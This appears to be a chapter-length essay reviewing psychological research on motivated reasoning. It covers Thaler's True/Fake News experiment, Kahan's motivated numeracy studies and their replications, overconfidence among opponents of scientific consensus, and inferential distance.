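Thaler designed an experiment in which the evidence gave participants no reason to update their beliefs. In June 2018, he asked Americans recruited online for numerical answers to factual questions, most of them on political topics. One question gave the rate of murder and manslaughter in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, as 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016. The answer was 53. Participants had to give a guess they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low, which is the median of their beliefs.

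Each participant then received a message that the answer was either greater or less than their guess. The message came at random from "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants had to estimate the chance that it came from True News. Better guesses and estimates raised their chance of winning $10.

Suppose a participant guesses 60 and reads that the answer is greater. True News would send that message if the rate was above 60, and Fake News would send it if the rate was below 60. The participant's guess gives each case a 50 percent chance, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The same is true of the opposite message. The guess already reflects how strongly participants believe that crime rose or fell under Obama, so they should trust both messages equally. If a Republican trusts "greater" more than "less", the obvious explanation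 is that they want the higher answer to be true.

The 897 participants who preferred one party thought that messages favouring their own side were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages favouring the other side, with a standard error of 0.6 points. Thaler found such a gap on eight of the nine political topics, including gun laws, and it was wider among stronger partisans. He also asked neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. Participants trusted messages about these about 4 points less than political messages favouring their own side and 5 points more than those favouring the other side. A preregistered replication a year later confirmed the main results.

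These figures allow a rough estimate of the wish term. Average trust was 57 percent, so a 9-point gap means about 62 percent trust in welcome messages and 53 percent in unwelcome ones, or odds of about 1.6 and 1.1. The wish multiplied the odds by about 1.2 for welcome news and divided them by about 1.2 for unwelcome news. This effect is much weaker than that of a careful study with a likelihood ratio of 3, but it is present even when there is nothing to learn from the message.

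Participants also trusted Fake News more than True News on political topics, by 6 points, though not on neutral ones. People who have reasoned wishfully in the past tend to hold beliefs that are wrong in the direction they prefer, so false messages tend to support their existing errors. If a Republican guesses 60 when the truth is 53, True News reports that the answer is lower, and Fake News reports that it is higher.

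The messages also affected beliefs about the topics. Half the participants could revise their guesses, and they were more likely to follow a message that favoured their party. They were also more likely to follow messages that moved them away from the average guess than messages that moved them towards it, so their beliefs grew further apart even though the messages contained no information.

Thaler considered whether participants were only cheering for their side. That would have made their first guesses partisan, but it would not explain why they then shifted further towards their party. A harder objection to answer is that people guess hastily at first and reach their real, more partisan opinion only when they see the question again. Participants spent about as long on welcome news (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome news (14.8 seconds), which is evidence against this objection but does not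 entirely rule it out. The experiment also measures only the product of susceptibility (φ) and motive (m), so it cannot show whether strong partisans have stronger motives or are more susceptible to them.

Little and Nunnari praise the design's sharpness but note that real news rarely takes this form. Experiments in which the messages do carry information have had mixed results. Thaler lists three that found people respond more to good news than to bad, and five that did not. He suggests that people generally change their minds too little, and that this hides the effect of what they wish were true in such experiments. That is also a sign that the effect is modest.

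### Answers people do not believe

People can also give survey answers that suit their side while knowing or suspecting that the answers are wrong, which is called expressive responding. A Republican who tells an interviewer that unemployment rose under Obama may know the true figure and be using the question to show disapproval.

Khanna and Sood (2017), in *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*, tested how much apparent bias comes from such answers, using a task that Dan Kahan and his colleagues had developed. Participants saw a table of cities with and without bans on carrying concealed handguns. In one version, crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in 75, and it rose in 107 cities without a ban and fell in 21. The ratio of rises to falls was about 3 to 1 with a ban and 5 to 1 without one, so cities with a ban did better, although looking only at the largest number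 might suggest the opposite. Another version swapped the column headings, which reversed the result. Participants were asked to report what the data showed, not what they thought of gun control.

After the table had disappeared, Khanna and Sood offered a randomly chosen group an extra ten cents for the right answer. Because the offer came so late, it could change what people reported but not how carefully they had read the table. Here are the percentages who answered correctly, from two experiments with 1,290 people who had passed a short test of numerical skill:

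| | Unwelcome result, no payment | Welcome result, no payment | Unwelcome result, payment | Welcome result, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of concealed carry | 42.6 | 54.6 | 40.1 | 54.0 |
| Opponents of concealed carry | 41.0 | 55.5 | 57.0 | 53.1 |

Without payment, supporters and opponents of concealed carry both scored 12 to 14 points lower when they disliked the result. A ten-cent payment removed this gap among opponents but did not change it among supporters. The change among opponents was only just statistically significant. In a third experiment with a broader sample, payment raised opponents' score on the table with the unwelcome result from 25.6 to 32.5 percent, while supporters' score again stayed the same, at about 33 percent.

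A similar table about the minimum wage gave mixed results. Opponents of an increase were 27 points worse at reporting an unwelcome result than a welcome one. Payment cut the gap to 16 points, though chance could explain that reduction. Supporters of an increase did better on the unwelcome result than on the welcome one, 87 percent against 76, the opposite of what wishful reading would produce.

Payment also shifted the bias to participants' judgments of the gun study's quality. They rated how well done and convincing the study was on a scale from 0 to 10. Without payment, the result hardly affected their ratings. With payment, they rated the study 0.4 points higher when they liked its result, and the gap was over a point among people who had reported the result correctly. It seems that some people will correctly report a finding they dislike and then criticise the study.

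Expressive responding is probably common in ordinary surveys. Khanna and Sood cite two earlier studies in which incentives for accuracy reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions by as much as half. In one of them, stressing the importance of accuracy worked about as well as offering an extra dollar.

Paying participants separates sincere answers from insincere ones, but it does not separate wishful thinking from prior beliefs. A gun owner who could not work out the table might well guess that it showed what he already believed about guns, and ten cents would not change that. In the third experiment, only 10 percent of participants were both certain of their answer and wrong. The gap that remained among supporters of concealed carry could therefore come from wishful reading or from uncertain people relying on their prior beliefs.

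### Assigning a side at random

Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that a test can separate motivated reasoning from strong prior beliefs only if researchers manipulate what people want to be true. Democrats and Republicans have read different things and hope for different things, so comparing them always mixes the two effects. *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* (Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski, 2026) avoids this problem by creating new groups.

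*Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which Americans took a fake personality test. The test supposedly placed them in Team Spain or Team Greece, but the assignment was random. Some participants had no team. Participants then judged whether statements were true or false, including the claim that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. Because the teams were assigned at random, members of one team knew as much about each country, on average, as members of the other.

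The researchers analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates truth sensitivity (the ability to tell true statements from false ones) from the acceptance threshold (the willingness to accept statements at all). Suppose someone accepts 70 percent of true statements and 50 percent of false ones when they favour Spain, but 50 percent of true and 30 percent of false ones when they favour Greece. By the theory's standard measure, this person tells true from false equally well in both cases, but accepts statements that favour Spain more readily. A review by Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, treats this difference in thresholds as a separate source of error, alongside poor truth sensitivity and a general tendency to believe or doubt everything.

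Across two experiments with 1,411 people, participants had lower thresholds for accepting statements that favoured their team. Hubeny and colleagues conclude that protecting an identity can bias judgement even when knowledge does not differ. This is good evidence that a wish is enough to bias judgement, since a real identity would presumably matter more than one assigned by a short quiz. The bias could still come from belief rather than a wish, because people who think well of themselves and learn that they have a Spanish sort of personality might infer that Spain is admirable and so find favourable claims about it more plausible. The experiments also do not show how much of the gap between real Democrats and Republicans is due to identity, because real partisans differ in knowledge.

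*Believe What You Will* (Jettinghoff, 2025) poses a different challenge to the purely Bayesian explanation. A strong prior can justify extra doubt about a good study with a surprising result. But Jettinghoff found that people also count weak information, such as an anecdote or one non-expert's opinion, as "evidence" when it supports a view they like. An anecdote is weak because people can find one for almost any claim, true or false, whether or not they like it. People could still make this mistake without wishful thinking, by counting a prior belief twice. But in two further experiments, Jettinghoff gave people a moral motive for a conclusion, and even those who believed in going strictly by the evidence then counted anecdotes that favoured it as evidence.

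Jettinghoff's other results cast doubt on Kunda's view that people need to feel objective. Many participants openly approved of letting moral, social or emotional goals influence their factual beliefs. Those who approved of social and emotional influences showed a self-serving bias, and those who disapproved did not.

### Distrust that experience can correct

Partisans trust their own side's sources more, which may reflect loyalty or a reasonable guess about who is reliable. *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) tested these explanations in three experiments that repeatedly showed participants messages from sources on both sides, along with feedback on which sources were right.

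At first, participants relied more on sources from their own side, especially if they were strongly hostile to the other side. As feedback accumulated, that preference shrank and sometimes reversed, and supporters of both parties came to rely on whichever sources were accurate. They learned as well from political messages as from neutral ones. Paying them for accuracy made no difference, which suggests that they already wanted to be right. They learned less well when the sources' reliability was less certain.

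If the initial preference had come mainly from motivated reasoning, people should have kept it, or at least learned more slowly about politics than about neutral subjects. The result fits better with a prior belief that one's own side is more reliable, which feedback then corrected. But the experiment made correction unusually easy, since listeners to a public debate rarely get such feedback.

Distrust of sources does not fully explain why people resist contrary facts. The UCLA Anderson Review describes surveys by Lilley and Wheaton, in which 2,000 volunteers answered questions on issues such as racial bias in policing, gun control and climate change. Many kept their original beliefs even when the contrary facts came from sources they trusted. Little and Nunnari report that Lilley and Wheaton also compared how people respond to information presented as fact and as a hypothetical. People have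 less reason to resist a hypothetical, and they changed their beliefs less when the information was presented as fact, particularly when it was unfavourable to their views.

### How large the motivated part is

Hutmacher and colleagues conclude that motivated reasoning exists and note that researchers have replicated the basic effect many times. These replications are less reassuring than usual, because repeating an experiment that cannot separate wishes from prior beliefs only confirms that people rate evidence by whether it agrees with their views. Better evidence comes from the few designs that rule out one of the two explanations.

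Researchers also disagree about where in the process a wish has its effect. Hutmacher and colleagues cite a proposal that people cannot control the final step of updating a belief, only which evidence they seek out and how they examine it. If so, the wish belongs inside the formula's evidence term rather than in a separate term. Thaler's participants had no evidence to seek out, but they could still have searched their memories for reasons to trust a message. Rigoli's *Bayes or Pascal?* presents a formal model of motivated reasoning in which the mind unconsciously makes something like a decision about what to believe, based on the value of holding a belief as well as its probability.

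Researchers also disagree about what an unbiased answer would be. When people rate a study's strength on a seven-point scale, no rating is the correct one. Some theorists think it is rational to examine unwelcome evidence more critically, while others think people should judge a study's methods the same way whatever it found. Hutmacher and colleagues consider this a question about standards that experiments cannot settle.

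On present evidence, motivated reasoning plays a real but moderate role. In Thaler's data, differences in how much people trusted welcome news explained 13 percent of the variation in their political beliefs, while age, gender, race, education, income, religion and home state together explained 7 percent. Both figures are correlations, and the first may partly reflect people's beliefs shaping what they want to be true.

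Prior beliefs affect how people respond to a single piece of evidence much more than wishes do. A, who began at 90 percent, fell to 61 percent after reading a study that found the claim false. If A had also wanted the claim to be true, as strongly as the average participant in Thaler's experiment did, A would have fallen to 66 percent. The wish would have made a difference of 5 points, and A would still have fallen by more than 20. This assumes that wishes affect beliefs about a claim as much as they affect trust in a source, which is plausible but uncertain.

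Clear evidence reduces motivated reasoning. Onishi's *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?* (2026) studied the "Partygate" scandal over gatherings in the British government during the COVID-19 pandemic. A video came out unexpectedly during a nationally representative survey, and even supporters of the governing party lowered their rating of the government's performance. Onishi argues that partisans reason less wishfully when both the evidence of serious misconduct and the responsibility for it are clear. Khanna and Sood similarly found less bias on their minimum wage table, which was easier to read because it gave percentages.

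Motivated reasoning also depends on the situation. Little and Nunnari found none when people learned which party backed a ballot measure, but did find it when people had to argue for a side. Hutmacher and colleagues add that wishes influence beliefs most when information is ambiguous and when the belief is central to a person's identity. Studies of permitless carry are ambiguous to most readers, and gun ownership is part of many Americans' identity, so wishes probably matter more in that debate than in most.

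The effect of a moderate bias could still accumulate. In Thaler's model, a person's wish for a particular answer shifts their belief every time new information arrives. If the wish multiplied the odds by 1.2 each time, ten evenly balanced messages would take someone from 50 to 86 percent. Experiments that measured beliefs before and after people read mixed evidence have rarely found them moving apart, so the bias is probably weaker than this for real studies, or fades between them. If each new study favours the truth by a ratio well above 1.2, a wishful reader will still reach it, but later than someone with no preferred answer.

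## Whether knowledge and numerical skill reduce partisan error

Experiments have generally found that numerical skill makes people more accurate at reading evidence, but that skilled people still do better when the right answer suits them, by at least as much as less skilled people do. The best-known experiment found the largest partisan bias among the most numerically skilled people, but most later experiments have not reproduced that result. Teaching people how studies work and how to handle their numbers may therefore make them harder to mislead without correcting the distortion caused by their wishes and prior beliefs.

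### Poor understanding or group loyalty

*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) compares two explanations of public conflict over science. One, the "science comprehension thesis", holds that the public knows little science and relies on quick intuition, which exaggerates vivid dangers. People therefore misunderstand scientists and are easy to deceive. Proponents of this view usually recommend better science teaching, or leaving decisions about risk to expert regulators.

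Kahan's own explanation is identity-protective cognition, the thesis that people interpret evidence in ways that keep them in line with their group. An ordinary person's mistaken belief about climate change has no real effect on the climate, because one person's votes and purchases are too small to matter. But a person who takes the view that friends and colleagues associate with the other side may lose trust, standing and even work. It therefore makes sense for each individual to interpret the evidence as the group expects. When everyone does so, the public is slow to accept the facts, and everyone suffers from the resulting policies.

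Kahan and colleagues stress that this happens only on a few subjects. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections. On most questions people accept the best available evidence without being able to check it, because they are good at working out who knows what. That changes when a factual claim becomes a sign of membership in one of two rival groups.

Both explanations predict that partisans will misread politically charged evidence, but they differ on who will misread it most. If poor understanding is the cause, the gap between partisans should narrow as skill rises. The gap should widen if the cause is group loyalty, because skilled people have the same reason as everyone else to protect their standing in the group and are better able to do so.

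### Who counts as an expert

Two earlier studies by Kahan's group first supported the loyalty explanation. Both sorted Americans by values as well as by party. Some favour clear social ranks and think individuals should look after themselves, while others favour equality and collective responsibility. The first group tends to doubt that industry and guns are dangerous, and the second tends to worry about both.

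In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) asked participants whether an author was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. The author had a doctorate, taught at a leading university and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. The researchers varied only the author's position on climate change, nuclear waste or concealed handguns. Participants were much more likely to call the author an expert when that position was common among people who shared their values. When the author described climate change as an established danger, people with individualistic values were over 70 percentage points less likely than people with egalitarian values to consider the author an expert.

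If people on each side mainly recognise as experts those who agree with them, both sides can sincerely report that most experts are on their side, so counting experts may not settle a technical question for listeners. The experiment does not show that wishful thinking caused these judgements, however, because strong prior beliefs could produce the same ones.

In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested about 1,500 American adults on basic science and numerical problems, and asked how serious a risk climate change posed. People with the highest scores were on average slightly less worried than others, though they should have been the most worried if ignorance explained the public's lack of concern. Concern rose a little with scores among people with egalitarian and communitarian values and fell among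 those with hierarchical and individualistic values, so the two groups differed most among the highest scorers.

Kahan's group has reported the same pattern elsewhere, according to summaries in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*. Religious and non-religious Americans disagree more about evolution when they score higher on the cognitive reflection test, a set of problems whose obvious answers are wrong. Even people who score well on a standard measure of open-minded thinking are more divided over climate change than people who score lower. Curiosity about science was an exception, since people who scored high on it engaged more openly with information that went against their politics.

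These comparisons are correlations, and motivated reasoning is only one possible explanation. People who know more science probably also follow politics more closely, and so know better which view their side holds. They may also have read more of its arguments. To find out whether skilled people misuse their skill, researchers had to give partisans the same evidence and ask a question with a right answer.

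### Reading a two-by-two table

The 2017 study did this with the small table that Khanna and Sood later used in their payment experiment. In the nonpolitical version, participants read about a test of a new cream for skin rashes. Some patients used the cream and others did not, and after two weeks the researchers counted how many in each group had got better or worse.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total | Share who got better |
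|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

Participants saw only the four counts in the first two columns. They had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who did not. Since 74.8 percent is less than 83.6 percent, the right answer is that they were more likely to get worse.

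Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that two shortcuts would give the wrong answer. One is to look only at the cream's users, of whom 223 improved and 75 did not. This ignores that most non-users improved too. The other is to compare the 223 users who improved with the 107 non-users who improved. This ignores that more than twice as many patients used the cream. If users had improved at the same rate as non-users, about 249 of the 298 would have improved, 26 more than did.

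The political version was the gun table that Khanna and Sood used. It presented the same numbers as data on crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Each version had two forms, with the column headings swapped, and each participant saw one of the four tables.

In 2013 the polling firm YouGov recruited the 1,111 participants, a varied national sample. They averaged 3.7 correct answers on nine questions that measured numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Across all four versions of the table, 59 percent chose the wrong answer, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

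### The original result

Numerical skill helped a great deal on the skin cream problem, but only at the top of the numeracy scale. Forty-eight percent of people in the upper half of the scale answered correctly, compared with 75 percent of those in roughly the top tenth, who got seven or more of the scale's questions right. Democrats and Republicans of equal skill did equally well.

On the gun tables, only 57 percent of that top tenth answered correctly. How much skill helped depended on whether the right answer suited the reader. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model of the answers to estimate how much more likely a person who got seven numeracy questions right was to answer correctly than a person of the same politics who got three right. The table gives the difference in percentage points, with the margin of error.

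| | Right answer suits their politics | Right answer goes against their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (± 16) | 3 (± 16) |
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (± 20) | 11 (± 20) |

Among people with low numeracy, those whose politics the data supported were 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly than those whose politics it contradicted. Among people with high numeracy, the gap was 45 percentage points.

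Kahan and colleagues explain the pattern by selective effort. Suppose the data show that the ban reduced crime. At a glance the ban seems to have failed, because crime rose in 223 of the cities that had it and fell in only 75. A conservative who is good with numbers likes that answer and stops. A liberal who is equally good dislikes it, looks again, compares the proportions and finds the mistake. A liberal who is poor with numbers also dislikes the answer but cannot find what is wrong with it. On this account, skilled people are more divided because only they can find the mistake, and they look for it only when they dislike the first answer.

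As in Kelly's example of Cebes, the same behaviour need not involve a wish for a particular answer, because a person who already thinks gun bans work has reason to check a surprising result. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, examine how the effect is supposed to come about. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, note that skilled people may simply defer more to their prior beliefs.

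The result also called for caution because the 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points. The data were compatible with an effect of numeracy anywhere from about 4 to 36 points.

### The dispute over the first replication

In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), published the same year as Kahan's study, Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman gave students a series of table problems like his. They found motivated reasoning in general, but no sign that the more numerate students were more prone to it.

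Kahan objected that the experiment could not have found the effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman published the emails that followed. Ballarini agreed that "replication" was the wrong word for part of the work. Sloman conceded that the sample was far smaller than Kahan's and contained few conservatives. But he stood by the report and noted that each student had solved more problems than Kahan's participants had.

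Brandt (2017), in *Key Insight*, explains why giving each participant more tables does not help much here. It makes it easier to measure how the same people respond to different tables, but comparing numerate people with innumerate ones, or conservatives with liberals, requires enough people of each kind. The experiment had 66 participants, of whom 1 percent (at most one person) were conservative, so it provided almost no evidence about conservatives.

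Kahan and Peters made the same criticism in a reply and reported that their own replication had succeeded. Their objection to the small student sample was fair, and by their reasoning, a test on a large sample that represented the American public could settle the matter.

### Larger replications

Stagnaro and colleagues ran that test in January 2022. They used AmeriSpeak, a panel that a research organisation recruits at random from American households, and checked beforehand with one of the original researchers that the panel met the earlier objections. They had 2,355 participants, about twice as many as the original study. Each participant saw the original numbers in a table about one of five subjects: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes.

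Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate participants were also more accurate, by almost the same amount whether or not the right answer suited their politics. The estimated slope was 0.111 when it did and 0.110 when it did not. Kahan's thesis requires the second slope to be close to zero.

The result on gun control, the subject of the original experiment, leaned in the opposite direction. The less numerate half did 19 points better when the table suited them, and the more numerate half only 2 points better, though the difference between the halves could be due to chance. The pattern looked like Kahan's only on taxation, and chance could explain that too.

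Stagnaro and colleagues also tested whether people's prior beliefs about the subject explained the 9-point advantage. After accounting for these beliefs, they found that people were still 8 points more likely to be right if the answer suited their political identity, and another 6 points more likely if it matched their prior belief. Identity therefore seems to matter in its own right, although a rough measure of belief may have caused some of belief's effect to be attributed to identity.

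The 2023 paper lists ten earlier replication attempts by other teams. One, in Australia, reproduced the original finding, six did not, and three had mixed results. The paper counts *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) among the mixed results. In that study, Persson, Andersson and colleagues tested 3,000 participants and published their analysis plan in advance. Across their versions of the task, they found no general tendency for numeracy to widen the political gap.

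Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, separated bias towards one's own side from plain misreading. They showed each of their British participants, 556 in one experiment and 1,198 in another, two invented studies of rules to cut carbon dioxide emissions. One study found that the rules reduced emissions, and the other found that they increased them. A person who gave the same verdict on both must have misread one. A person whose verdicts leaned towards their own view of such rules showed motivated reasoning, in the researchers' broad sense of the term. Numerate participants were better at seeing that the two studies disagreed, but their numeracy was unrelated to how strongly their opinions influenced their verdicts.

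The strongest recent evidence for something like Kahan's effect comes from Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*. They gave 1,000 Americans recruited online either the skin-cream or the gun problem. Numeracy increased bias when they classified people by the opinion they had given beforehand on whether gun control, or a new skin cream, would make things worse, but not when they classified people by party and ideology. More numerate people's answers depended more on whether the data agreed with that earlier opinion, and this was equally true of both problems.

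If the same effect appears with a fictitious skin cream, group loyalty cannot explain it, because nobody's standing among friends depends on the cream. Numerate people would then seem to have made more use of what they already believed. Yu and Opfer ran this analysis only after their planned one had failed, so it needs repeating. Their sample was also unusual, because party and ideology only weakly predicted opinions on gun control.

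Yu and Opfer showed some participants the figures as two shaded lines of equal length, one for each group, instead of a table. Each line showed the share of cities or patients with each outcome, so participants could compare proportions at a glance. Accuracy rose from 43 percent with the table to 56 percent with the lines. The lines helped as much on the question about skin cream as on the one about guns, which suggests that they made the calculation easier but did not reduce partisan bias.

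Together, these studies give little support to the claim that numerical skill makes partisans more biased, and they only partly support the comprehension thesis. Skilled people misread fewer tables, but in the largest American sample and both British ones they favoured their own side about as much as everyone else did.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Kahan had assumed that people who reached a correct answer that favored their side had done the arithmetic. His group argued that if partisans had picked their side's answer without looking at the data, unskilled partisans would have done as well as skilled ones on tables that supported their side, but they did worse.

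In *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*, McKenna and Dunning (2024) studied people's reasons as well as their answers. Across three studies, 2,799 participants interpreted data about gun control. As in earlier research, they gave more right answers when the data suited their politics. Numerical ability and effort both predicted right answers, but neither was related to the size of this partisan advantage.

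People reached the right conclusion more often when the data supported their politics, but the additional right conclusions rested on wrong reasons rather than valid statistical ones. In the table, for example, crime fell in 223 cities with a ban and rose in 75, while it fell in 107 cities without one and rose in 21. An opponent of the ban might say that it failed because crime rose in 75 cities with a ban and in only 21 without one. The conclusion is right, but the reason is invalid because there were more than twice as many cities with a ban. Anyone who wants the ban to have failed can make that comparison, whatever their score on a numeracy test.

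This would explain why so many replications found that people did better when the correct answer suited their politics, but that this advantage did not grow with numerical skill. Partisans need only a reason that sounds good enough, even if it is invalid. This explanation also fits Kunda's view that people accept a conclusion they like once they can build a presentable case for it.

McKenna and Dunning tested two other explanations. One was that participants were guessing because the task forced them to choose, but the pattern did not depend on forced guessing. The other was that they were cheering for their side and ignoring the data. In that case their stated reasons should not have affected their later answers, but in the third study those reasons, right or wrong, had some influence from one scenario to the next. Statistical training did not reduce the bias. So although a course that teaches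 the right comparison will make people more accurate in general, they may still stop thinking when they reach a convenient answer.

### When educated people are more biased

Judging the news requires people to draw on what they know and whom they trust, whereas a table puzzle supplies all the evidence they need. In *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) gave a 16-question news quiz to broadly representative samples in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom. The questions covered immigration, climate change, inequality and what the researchers call science, a mix of public health and controversial claims such as those about water fluoridation. Participants earned money for right answers. The researchers measured cognitive ability with a short test of abstract reasoning and used education as a second measure.

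Their model of what a participant does makes plain why ability might help, and when it might not. Suppose a person can work out the answer with probability q, at some cost in effort. Being right is worth 1 if the truth is welcome, and only 1 − v if it is unwelcome, where v is how much the person minds. In the simplest case, half the true answers are welcome and half are not. The two choices are then worth:

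working it out = ½q + ½q(1 − v) − cost of effort

always choosing one's own side = ½

With q at 0.8 and v at 0.2, working out the answer is worth 0.72 minus the effort, so it is worthwhile if the effort is below 0.22. For someone with stronger feelings, whose v is 0.6, it is worth 0.56 minus the effort, which must then be below 0.06. Able people need less effort to reach the same precision, so more of them should work out the answer. Harder topics take more effort for everyone, so more people should fall back on their side's answer. The prediction about ability holds only if able people do not also feel more strongly, because a higher v can cancel the advantage of needing less effort.

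People who scored higher on the reasoning test, and people with more education, judged the news more accurately, even when the truth went against their views. Cefala and colleagues measure bias as the gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome answers, and across all topics together ability neither widened nor narrowed it. That gap was as large as the difference in accuracy between people very low and people very high in both reasoning and education. The quiz was harder than those in earlier studies and produced more bias, as the model predicts.

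On the science questions, education did not improve accuracy, and more educated people showed more bias. The model's assumption failed because education went together with stronger opinions on science, unlike on the other topics. Cefala and colleagues suggest that attitudes to science may be more closely tied to the identity of people with high cognitive ability.

The quiz had four science questions, and the right answers to two of them went against mainstream expert opinion. Trusting the mainstream is a good rule for someone who cannot check the facts, but on this quiz it would have produced two right answers and two wrong ones. Some of what Cefala and colleagues count as bias among the educated could therefore be a sensible habit of trusting experts. With so few questions, the result may also depend on which ones the researchers chose. The finding is still the kind of exception that Kahan's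 thesis predicts, since the thesis concerns only subjects that have become markers of group identity.

Participants then took the quiz again. Beside each question they saw their first answer and a report that was right three times out of four. They were reluctant to change their answers, especially when the first answer suited their views. This tendency was stronger on the science questions among people with higher reasoning scores. People who had overestimated their score in the first round were also less willing to learn from the reports.

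People with greater trust in institutions tended to show less bias, and people who voted for extremist parties tended to show more. These correlations do not show that building trust would reduce bias, but they suggest that a person's relationship to the sources of information matters as well as their skill in interpreting it.

### Knowing little and feeling sure

Genetically modified food is a useful comparison because it divides Americans by party much less than climate change does. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* (2019), Fernbach, Light and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of American adults how strongly they opposed such food and how well they thought they understood it, then tested their knowledge of general science and genetics. As opposition became more extreme, test scores fell and people's ratings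 of their own understanding rose. Most people who thought they knew more did know more, but among the most extreme opponents, those who thought they knew more knew less.

The researchers found similar results in representative samples from the United States, France and Germany, and for attitudes to gene therapy, a medical use of the same technology. They did not find the pattern for climate change. This roughly fits Kahan's distinction. On a subject that has not become a mark of party identity, the people furthest from the scientific consensus tend to know least, as the comprehension thesis holds. There are well-informed people on both sides of the climate change debate.

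*Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues* (Light, Fernbach and colleagues, 2022) extended this work by comparing seven subjects on which scientists largely agree, including vaccines, nuclear power, homeopathy and evolution, and adding questions about COVID-19. Overall, the strongest opponents of the consensus again scored lowest and rated their own knowledge highest. The link was weaker on subjects tied to political or religious identity.

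Part of this pattern could come from how people fill in surveys. Someone who always ticks the end of every scale will report both extreme opposition and excellent understanding, and someone who answers carelessly will also score badly on the test. Even if the pattern is real, the studies do not show whether ignorance produces opposition or whether committed opponents feel well informed because they hold a firm view. Teaching would help only if ignorance is at least part of the cause.

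It would also have to reach people who see no need for it. In Cefala and colleagues' quiz, overconfident people were slower to change a wrong answer when a mostly reliable report contradicted them, and people who overrate their knowledge of genetics probably respond to corrections the same way.

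## How well people understand the claims they oppose

Fernbach and colleagues found that the extreme opponents of genetically modified food they tested knew little about genetics. These opponents may still have known why most scientists consider the food safe, since a person can be wrong about a subject and still describe the other side's case accurately. A debater who can't describe that case accurately will spend the debate answering claims that nobody made.

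Understanding a claim one opposes involves three abilities, and a person can have one and lack another. A supporter of permitless carry who hears about Parker's study may or may not know what Parker claims and on what grounds. Someone who knows this may still not follow why those grounds would convince anybody. Someone who follows the reasoning may still not believe that Parker reasoned this way, suspecting that Parker disliked guns first and found the numbers later. People often argue, without separating these abilities, that the surer someone is, the less they can take in a case against their view. Alexander's trapped priors would be an extreme version of this argument.

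### Why an unfamiliar claim sounds absurd

People sometimes fail to follow an argument because it starts too far from what they already accept. LessWrong's *Inferential Distance* defines that distance as the number of steps or concepts a person still needs to grasp a point. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), which argues that both speakers and listeners underestimate the distance. Speakers go back one step when they need to go back several, and listeners who hear a claim with no visible support conclude that the speaker is foolish or mad.

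Yudkowsky gives the example of a biologist who defends evolution as "the simplest explanation". A physicist will find this a strong argument, because the history of physics has taught physicists to value simple theories. Someone without that training will find it only mildly interesting. The biologist then seems arrogant to this listener for relying on it so heavily, and the listener seems stupid to the biologist for dismissing it.

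Some arithmetic shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a claim is true only if five independent steps all hold. A specialist who knows the evidence gives each step a 95 percent chance, so the claim has a 77 percent chance (0.95 to the fifth power). A newcomer with no opinion on any step gives each one 50 percent, so the claim has a 3 percent chance. The specialist then explains the steps one at a time, and the newcomer fully accepts each explanation.

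| Steps explained | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer's belief in the claim | 3% | 6% | 11% | 21% | 41% | 77% |

The newcomer still thinks the claim is almost certainly false after one good explanation, and nearly half of the total gain comes at the last step. A specialist who expected quick agreement would probably give up long before that step. The figures are only an illustration, since real listeners may also believe a claim on authority or for unrelated reasons.

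Yudkowsky explains the habit by evolution. He argues that our ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people, without writing, where everyone shared the same background knowledge, so nobody had to explain more than one new idea at once. He doesn't test this explanation, but his main point doesn't depend on it.

Sometimes adding more steps to an argument would not help, because the two sides start from different premises. *Why it's so hard to talk about Consciousness* (Rafael Harth, 2023) describes online arguments in which one person insists that "qualia", the felt qualities of experience, obviously exist, and the other keeps asking what the word means. Harth thinks people fall into two camps that disagree about what a theory of consciousness has to explain.

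Two camps in the debate about consciousness mean different things by the word. When a friend says he has a headache, both agree that a careful listener has to explain why he says so, since he might be lying to get some peace. They disagree about a person's own headache. One camp treats "I have a headache" as one more report from a brain, which could be mistaken, and thinks that explaining why people make such reports would explain everything that needs explaining. The other holds that nobody can be mistaken about having an experience, so a theory must explain the experience itself. Each camp finds the other silly for reasons that make sense from its own starting point.

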